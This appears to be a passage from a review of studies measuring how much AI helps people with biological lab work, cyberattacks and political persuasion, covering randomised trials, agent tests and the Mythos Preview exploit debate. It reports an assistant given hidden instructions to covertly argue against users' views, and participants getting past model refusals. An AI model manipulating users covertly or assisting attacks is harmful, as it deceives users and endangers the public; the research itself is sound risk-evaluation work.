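Zhang and colleagues similarly let participants in the control condition search the web but required them to avoid AI, including Google's AI summaries. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology worked through about 200 written questions on biology and related subjects, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, were each assigned to one condition and typically completed one longer computing task.

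AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they rise proportionally faster than accuracy. This odds ratio is also not directly comparable with the laboratory trial's risk ratios. For growing cells, the trial's risk ratio was 1.25, but its odds ratio was about 1.8.

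The gap remains large after this correction, and better models cannot explain it, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The studies differed most in how much of the work a model could do. Someone answering a written question can copy a correct answer from the screen, but someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and try again. On the written questions, the best model working alone usually scored higher than the novices using AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, it scored 49%, while the novices with AI scored 25%.

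The internet was also less useful for answering questions than for laboratory work. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the control group scored 5% and the AI group 28%. The test used questions chosen to be difficult to answer by searching, whereas the laboratory participants could find videos of the techniques they needed.

Scoring also made a difference. The computer study scored each answer separately, so people with AI could gain credit on many questions while failing most of them. The laboratory trial's main measure gave credit only to people who completed all three core tasks. On the trial's count of smaller steps, which is closer to the computer study's scoring, people with AI did better almost throughout.

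One exception in the computer study shows how much a stronger control group can matter. On a long virology task, the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for that task, so nobody had to find it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having AI. Some models' refusals to help with the task may also have contributed to the result.

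Safeguards otherwise seem to have made little difference. About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, since some participants may have met a refusal and not mentioned it.

The study's written results come from many questions but only ten participants, so ten other novices might have gained noticeably more or less. Some of the participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts.

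Novices with and without AI had the same time limits, although they could stop early if they were making no progress. Novices with AI outscored the study's experts on three of the four tests that allow a comparison, including virology troubleshooting, where they scored 28% and the experts 22%. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question on these tests, while novices had up to 90.

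Novices without AI hardly improved their scores with extra time. Experts might have gained more from it, since they would know how to use it. The study therefore shows that a novice with AI and plenty of time can match an expert who has no AI and less time. It doesn't show how either would compare with an expert who had the same 90 minutes.

These results also understate what current models can do. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, working alone, scored 58% on an updated version of the virology test, about twice what novices with AI scored in the study.

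### A ten-person pilot

The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues used OpenAI's older o1 model. Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still have appeared about a quarter of the time.

The gap between the groups appeared on the second of the task's three days. Everyone in the AI group and four of the five controls passed the first day, and everyone who reached the third day passed it. The paper describes one control success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but gives the total after two attempts as three. If the total is two, the final comparison with the AI group is two against four instead of three against four.

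The pilot also recorded ways that AI hindered volunteers. An earlier version of the set-up used a model with vision and speech, which gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model avoided that problem, but some volunteers found that reading its long answers slowed their work.

The researchers concluded that studies like theirs should focus on how AI helps, because they will rarely be large enough to measure how much it helps. Their other advice, to make the task harder for the control group, is risky. In the Active Site trial, the core sequence of tasks was so hard that almost nobody in the AI group could complete it either.

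### Whether novices are the right people to study

Critics of the Active Site trial object that it tested the wrong people. Past biological attackers have often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher. Trained people also know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a better model long before novices do. If so, a company that waits for a trial to show novice uplift will act too late.

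*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. When specialists tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, those who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

The laboratory trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped people grow cells. But it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work, so it could not compare novices with graduates.

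The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. In the United States, roughly 300 million people have no biology doctorate and 200,000 have one, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. If the same small fraction of each group wanted to cause mass harm, novices would account for more successful attacks unless an expert was at least 1,500 times as likely to succeed. For the gravest attacks, the gap in ability could be that wide, and an expert's attack might also do more damage. The argument is much stronger for harms that a novice has a realistic chance of causing.

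Novices are also easier to study. Two people who have never worked in a laboratory are more alike than a new graduate and a professor with twenty years' experience, so a trial of experts needs more participants or a different design. For example, each expert could do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in an order that varies between experts. This compares each expert with themselves, but it requires two equally difficult tasks, and experts who start with AI may learn something from it that helps with the second task.

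In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic instead compared specialists with non-specialists. It paired each of five biologists, two of whom specialised in plant disease, with an expert in using AI and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. The specialist pairs scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure.

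Every pair had AI, so the exercise does not measure uplift. It suggests that scientists from neighbouring fields can nearly match specialists when both have AI, but the gap might have been just as small without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Such judgements may be unreliable, because opinions about AI's usefulness moved in opposite directions in the two groups of the laboratory trial.

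Novices and experts pose different threats, and a null result for one group does not apply to the other. Someone deciding whether to release a model can conclude from the Active Site trial that mid-2025 AI did not produce a large absolute gain for novices over eight weeks. The trial does not rule out that AI would help a biology graduate who is stuck on one difficult step.

### Running such trials regularly

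A METR researcher who helped run the trial drew five personal lessons from it. The first is that a trial like this takes months, while companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers launched four new frontier models while this trial was under way. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using them to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every model are reliable.

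That schedule assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It would not work for an open-weight model, or where even a few months of higher risk would be unacceptable.

The second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. Preparing the trial took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for well-known biology benchmarks. The virology troubleshooting test cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench an estimated $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models now outperform experts on most benchmarks within months, which shortens the benchmarks' useful life. Once a trial's participants are in place, adding another AI model costs relatively little.

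Third, researchers should start piloting studies of expert teams, though these teams are harder to recruit and their problems may have no established measure of success. Fourth, nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. Participants may be slow to learn what a model can do, and outside developers may later build tools that make it more useful. METR's researcher therefore recommends weighing trials alongside other evidence.

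The last lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. Safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waited for the result might have to delay a release or go ahead without adequate protection.

The researcher also values the trial because it showed how well novices do without AI, which experts had disputed. Later studies can use the 6.6% figure for planning, but each will need its own control group, because the internet, the participants and their familiarity with AI will all have changed. After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review of the field, still cited the 2025 trial as evidence on laboratory work.

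## Cyber studies: ready-made tools, human skill and AI agents

A novice hacker can download software that does much of the work, whereas a novice in a biology laboratory has to do it by hand. Criminals also sell attack tools to one another, and some rent out ready-made attacks. An estimate of AI's uplift in cybercrime therefore has to start from what people already do with these tools.

### What criminals on forums use

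For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (making software by describing it to an AI model). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. They drew 600 of these at random, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI coding. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples were essential because forum members used AI far more often for things other than coding. The model had selected a small body of long conversations about AI coding, which would have been misleading by themselves.

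Low-skilled members found little use for AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, which other members sell, or give away once the scripts become less effective. Most of the people who did benefit could already program. They used chatbots to check errors and write routine code, often for a legitimate job or a hobby. Chatbots advertised as having no safeguards attracted a lot of excitement, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully. They also found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw.

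AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. These businesses already relied on automation and earned little from each page or victim, so they gained from higher volume. Most other cybercrime depends less on writing code than on administration, handling customers and getting the money out. Writing code therefore seldom limits it, just as producing content seldom limits political cheap fakes.

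The main analysis stops at the end of 2025, just before AI coding agents spread widely. Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 of them. From January, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, mostly to write the ordinary software that a criminal business needs. Newcomers complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful from it. The researchers concluded that AI had not caused major disruption to hacking by mid-2026.

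The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups and governments, and people who succeed with AI may keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that a valuable technique would normally create a market for tools and tutorials, and they found no such market. This is a good argument for techniques that somebody can package and sell, but it is weaker for commercial AI agents, because anyone can subscribe to one directly. For example, when forum members asked to buy bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the AI companies' own products.

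The forum study is good evidence of what low-skilled attackers would use without a new model, but measuring what they could achieve with one requires an experiment.

### Novices with chatbots

UK AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND to test whether AI helps people below expert level attack computer systems. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and gave 157 participants three chains of challenges, each representing a complete attack. Half the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the control groups worked without AI.

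RAND's summary does not list the other tools the control groups could use. If the groups could download ready-made attack software, they resembled the forum members. If they could only search and read, they were a weaker baseline, which would not explain why the trial found so little uplift.

AI produced no statistically significant increase in completion rates on most of the attack chains, for either novices or participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants.

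The trial was too small to show that novices gain more than technical participants. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on an 18-point difference could be as large as 22 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it combines the errors of two estimates.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant. Both comparisons also exclude people who didn't finish, so if AI helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers with AI and those without it differed in skill.

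AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. In the biology laboratory trial, AI similarly helped people make more progress on early steps but did not increase the number who finished. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those refused needed at least three follow-ups.

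Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, found a clearer benefit by counting steps instead of completed attacks. A "script kiddie" is someone who runs other people's attack software without understanding it well. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 AI models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks.

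A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen attempt with AI code would go further than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. With only eight tasks, this analysis could easily miss a real benefit.

Among people who worked in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. Part of this may be chance. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, some of the low scorers had been unlucky and would have done better next time anyway.

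In principle, a baseline of internet access includes the scripts that forum members prefer. In practice, it included them only if participants could find a suitable script and the rules let them run it. Completing one more step of an attack also falls far short of completing the attack, especially if the bottleneck comes later.

### Agents on the same challenges

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues published a second test of the RAND challenges. They used Claude Code, a program that lets an AI model run commands, read the results and try again. With the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. People in the earlier trial had eight hours, and most failed the harder challenges even with a chatbot.

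The researchers reused the challenges and compared the agents with the earlier participants, so the human baseline stayed the same. But the models were newer and now carried out the work themselves. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes because it did not test the new models as chatbots or the old ones as agents.

A chatbot's user has to understand its advice, enter the right commands, recognise an error and describe it accurately. Small failures add up over a long task. In an invented chain of ten steps, someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 11% of attempts:

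0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A trial of chatbots measures the model and its user together, so a weak result may come from the user's part in the work. Once an agent takes over that part, the old result is no longer a guide to what a novice can achieve. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 90% of ten-step tasks.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible, since their prompts contained no real cybersecurity knowledge and they intervened only when a process got stuck. But researchers, not novices, ran the agents. A novice might not notice a stuck process, or might stop after a refusal. The times and costs could also be slightly too low, because one model built on progress another had left on the target system.

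Studies in which people operate agents have weaker comparisons. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent system on similar challenges. It had no control group, so it compared the student's results with performance levels from a national competition.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a much larger comparison, covering 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 human-only teams in a 72-hour hacking competition. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. However, the teams registered themselves as one kind or the other. People who already knew how to set up an agent may have been more capable or more committed than the average entrant,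 so some of the 27-point difference may not be due to AI.

Money can also replace some of the operator's skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, in two attack scenarios on simulated networks, one with 32 steps and the other with seven. Increasing an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) improved its performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical ability to use the larger budget. A study that allows only a small budget may therefore underestimate what a well-funded novice could do.

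### Success, volume and choice of target

All these studies measure how well people or agents perform a task that researchers have set. AI could also increase the number of attacks or let criminals take on more valuable victims. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, include all three effects when they apply SaferAI's risk-modelling method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They give each effect a name:

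- Efficacy uplift is an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds.
- Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks.
- Target uplift is a greater ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims.

In a hypothetical example, a gang makes 100 attempts a year, succeeds in 10% of them and does $50,000 of damage per successful attack, for a total of $500,000. With AI, it makes 150 attempts, succeeds in 12% and chooses victims who lose $75,000 each. The total rises to $1.35 million, 2.7 times as much. An experiment that measured only the success rate would find a ratio of 1.2.

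To study target uplift, Murray and colleagues modelled pairs of scenarios in which the same type of attacker faces a small and a large target. One pair covers ransomware attacks on companies, and another covers sabotage of infrastructure sites. If AI makes large targets more attainable, attackers may move up to them even if their success rate against small targets stays the same.

SaferAI's researchers usually use a no-AI baseline, in which they assume that any AI the attackers have could not solve even the easiest task in the two benchmarks used to estimate uplift. Most of their attack statistics date from the previous two or three years, which they consider early enough to predate widespread use of AI by attackers.

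Their own evidence doesn't quite fit this assumption. They point out that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench benchmark in May 2024, but that is five of its 40 tasks. If some attackers were benefiting from AI by then, the baseline already includes a little of the uplift, and the estimated increase is slightly too small.

The model estimated that the best AI systems available at the time increased total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that a system able to reliably solve every task in the benchmarks would increase it significantly further. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, in proportions that varied between scenarios, and no single factor dominated. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, so the tentative evidence from RAND's trial that novices gain most may not hold for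 cybercrime as a whole.

The researchers selected scenarios in which they expected a noticeable effect, so seven out of nine does not mean that AI increases risk in 78% of cyber attacks. They also assumed that no safeguards limit attackers' use of a model's dangerous abilities. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the scenarios. For the rest, the researchers used language models in place of experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. Where both made estimates, the language models often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attempts than the human experts did.

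Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and the estimates have quickly become outdated. When they wrote, Claude 4.5 solved about 60% of Cybench. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged that Claude Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of that benchmark. Where the risk model relies on Cybench, its estimates for a perfect score are now closer to the truth than its estimates for the AI of 2025.

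### Could public models match a restricted one?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software first. The restriction limits misuse only to the extent that attackers can't do the same things with models already on the market. A dispute followed over how much Mythos Preview added to what those models could already do (the post-AI baseline).

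The two abilities at issue are finding a flaw in software and building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model with Anthropic's own public model, Opus 4.6. Given the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

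The Anthropic team also had Mythos Preview search whole software projects for flaws that nobody had reported. It found thousands that the company rated as serious, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. More than 99% of the flaws had not been fixed when the team published, so outsiders could check only a few examples.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE tested some of those examples on eight inexpensive public models, most of them open-weight. Fort isolated the faulty code and gave it to the models with some added context. All eight recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort argues that expertise and the system built around a model matter more than access to a particular model.

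Semgrep, which makes software for checking code, replied that recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five public models eight times each on the same two flaws. None gave a completely correct answer when given the whole file. They did better when given only the function (a short section of the program) that contained the flaw. In the FreeBSD case, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then identified the flaw in all eight tests, so their main difficulty had been locating it.

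A second security company got better results from public models. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 planned how to divide a file into sections, then examined each one separately. In all three runs, both models found the FreeBSD flaw and another in a security library. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced the remaining two cases.

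| Test | Models | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | The same Firefox flaws | 181 exploits against 2 |
| Fort | Eight inexpensive public models | Isolated faulty code with context | All recognised one flaw, one model fully explained the other |
| Semgrep | Five public models | A whole file, then one function | No fully correct answer from whole files, better results from single functions |
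| Vidoc Security | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | The right file, which the model divided up | Both found two of five flaws, Opus 4.6 found a third |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file tests but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs, where it worked through the file in sections. Much of the apparent difference between a restricted model and a public one could therefore come from how people use them.

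Even so, none of the three replies repeated Anthropic's search. All three started with code known to contain a serious flaw, whereas Mythos Preview had to search entire projects. Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000. A fair comparison of discovery would give a public model the same projects and the same budget without revealing where the flaws were.

False alarms matter too, because somebody has to check every report. When Fort gave six models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, only one correctly judged it safe in all three runs. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had not published how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms. Anthropic did report that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 flaws, but this figure doesn't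 measure what share of all the model's reports were false.

Evidence from real software is mixed. A Mythos Preview scan of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, found only one confirmed low-severity vulnerability. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a LessWrong forum review of the sceptics' arguments, contrasts this with Firefox, whose developers attributed 271 of the 423 security bugs they fixed in April 2026 to the model. Fort replied there that AISLE's system had found six more vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos scan. These cases have no control group, and Firefox's developers might have found many of the same bugs by searching just as hard with an older model.

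Epoch AI reached the same view of vulnerability discovery. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for finding them. Nobody can tell from the total how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more spending.

The evidence on exploits is much clearer. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In a test cited in the LessWrong review, Mythos Preview achieved a full takeover on 16 to 18 of 41 browser flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two.

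Critics have two counterexamples. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, outsiders had already used Opus 4.6 to build two working exploits for the FreeBSD flaw in about four hours, after its details became public. *How good is Mythos?* notes that Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, although GPT-5.5 costs a quarter to a fifth as much per token. The first shows that a public model could exploit one known flaw. The simulated attack tests a broader set of skills than exploit-building, and a difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to rank the models. Epoch adds that some early comparisons used a weaker, pre-release version of Mythos Preview.

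Anthropic's reason for the restriction fits this evidence. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The case for uplift over public models is strongest for this ability, which neither AISLE nor Vidoc tested by building exploits.

Everyone in the dispute has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the model, while AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell security products that compete with it or could work alongside other models. According to the LessWrong review, Schneier advises AISLE. These interests are a reason to look closely at what each side tested, which is easier here because the three security companies published much of their method.

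Both sides can be right about different attackers. If having a good system around a public model matters most, a skilled group that can build one has a strong alternative to Mythos Preview, but a novice does not. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. These engineers were far from ordinary novices, but the example suggests that a restricted model could add more for people who lack the expertise to get the same results from a public one.

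Any advantage over public models is also temporary. UK AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In 2025 open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. UK AISI cautions that these gaps don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Challenges, scripts and active defenders

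The challenges in these studies have a planted flaw and a known solution. Success shows that a person or an agent can carry out an attack, but an attacker with a suitable script might have done the same without AI. Suppose a novice could break into 60 of 100 test systems with ready-made scripts, and an agent could break into the same 60 and 20 more. The uplift is then 20 systems, but if a study's control group had no scripts and broke into none, the estimate would be 80.

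Scripts exist only for flaws that somebody has already worked on, and the free ones have often become much less effective. Sperisen and colleagues think agents make the main difference when no script exists. Low-skilled attackers used to need code from better programmers even to exploit a known flaw, and an agent can now write that code on request. The FreeBSD case suggests that this could matter most soon after a flaw becomes public. According to flyingpenguin, Opus 4.6 had produced its exploits three days after the official notice. A skilled person might have been as quick, but nobody ran that comparison.

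The test systems were also passive. Nobody was watching for intruders, blocking suspicious accounts or disconnecting machines. Active defenders would probably lower success rates both with and without AI, and the effect on uplift would depend on which fell further. These figures are invented:

| Target | Success with a ready-made script | Success with an agent | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
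| Passive | 5% | 90% | 85 points | 18 |
| Defended | 1% | 30% | 29 points | 30 |

Defenders who recognise familiar scripts would stop most of the attackers who lack AI, so the ratio rises even though the difference shrinks. Something like this may happen because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, many defences detect known patterns, and AI makes those patterns easier to vary. The opposite could happen if an agent's rapid trial and error set off alarms. Its success rate might then fall to 2%, leaving an uplift of one point.

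Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, though such tests would cost more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. The defenders would also need AI, because real defenders have it. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. If defenders find and fix a flaw first, neither a script nor an agent can exploit it on an updated system, so a test on unpatched software may overstate what attackers can do with or without AI.

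## Persuasion studies: silence, written messages, human persuaders and campaign costs

An attack on a computer usually either works or fails, but persuasion tends to move people's opinions by degrees. A friend, a leaflet or an advertisement might have moved the same opinion. Studies of AI persuaders therefore report an average shift, and its size depends on what the comparison group heard instead. At least five comparisons are possible:

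- Comparing AI with no message shows whether it persuades people at all.
- A fixed written message shows what the ability to reply adds.
- An ordinary person shows whether AI could replace volunteers or casual staff.
- A trained persuader shows whether AI can do better than the people a well-funded group could hire.
- An existing campaign shows whether someone who wants to change many minds would gain by switching to AI.

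In a "no message" comparison, researchers usually have the control group chat or watch a video about something unrelated, so that both groups spend their time in a similar way. Comparing AI with a written message instead can give a much smaller estimated effect. Political scientists who tested this found little evidence that talking with an AI persuades people much more than reading a single generic message. For misuse, the comparisons with written messages, human persuaders and campaign costs matter most, because anyone trying to influence voters can already write messages, hire people and buy advertisements.

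### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, which shows how the estimate falls as the baseline gets stronger. The team, which included UK AISI researchers, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy, on a 100-point scale, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

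The human persuaders came from four groups:

- 132 ordinary online workers earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth.
- 87 selected laypeople, the top performers among 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament, earned £24 an hour.
- 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions, earned £30 an hour. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.
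- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations each, earned £140 an hour and saw the issues a week in advance.

The best performers in the last three groups could win up to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus averaging about £8 per conversation, based on how they performed relative to AI.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

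| Persuader | Shift compared with the neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points, or 14 in the experiment with the coached debaters. Its uplift was therefore about 13 points over a neutral chat, 8 over an ordinary person and 4 over the best-prepared people the researchers could find. All three differences were statistically significant.

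Most of AI's lead seems to have come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Someone misusing AI would have no reason to slow it down that much, so the full-speed result is the relevant one for typed conversation. But typing puts human persuaders at a disadvantage. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, far slower than people speak. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign could let its staff paste prepared answers or talk to voters at their doors. It could also recruit people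 the voters already know, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to them. The experiments show that AI is more persuasive than people in text chat, but its lead over what a campaign would otherwise do could be larger or smaller.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. It used 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to that charity. In the June 2026 analysis, canvassers increased the average donation by about 6 pence and AI by about 17 pence, both compared with a neutral chat.

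Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 11 pence is fairly certain, with an interval of about 6 to 15 pence. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from zero to 13 pence.

Donations were worth testing separately because changes in opinion poorly predict changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the models and strategies that changed opinions the most did not reliably change behaviour the most.

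### Eight weeks of hints or one open conversation

In the British experiments, everyone in the persuasion groups had a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to one of three groups for the next eight:

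- The control group kept the ordinary assistant.
- The covert group got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The open group kept the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote 1 percentage point towards the side the assistant had argued for, compared with 21 points after one open conversation.

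Both figures use a no-message baseline. The researchers compared the covert group with everyone who had used the ordinary assistant, before the open group had its persuasive conversation. They compared the open group with control participants who had just chatted about autumn. Neither figure measures what an advertisement or a human persuader would have achieved.

The 1-point estimate has an interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. A more sensitive three-question index showed a barely significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

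Lower exposure explains part of this tenfold gap. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Correcting for the people who never received an argument roughly doubles the covert effect, to 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

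Length and timing probably explain much of the rest. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people in the covert group who had an opening for an argument in the final 24 hours, the corrected effect was 0.14, though they were not a random sample of the group.

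Openness itself is unlikely to explain the open group's advantage. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations about conspiracy theories and found that warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not make the AI detectably less persuasive.

The 21-point figure and the 13 points in the British experiments are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. The first counts people who switched between supporting a proposal and not supporting it, while the second is an average movement on a 100-point scale. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points out of 100, so the two teams found almost the same effect.

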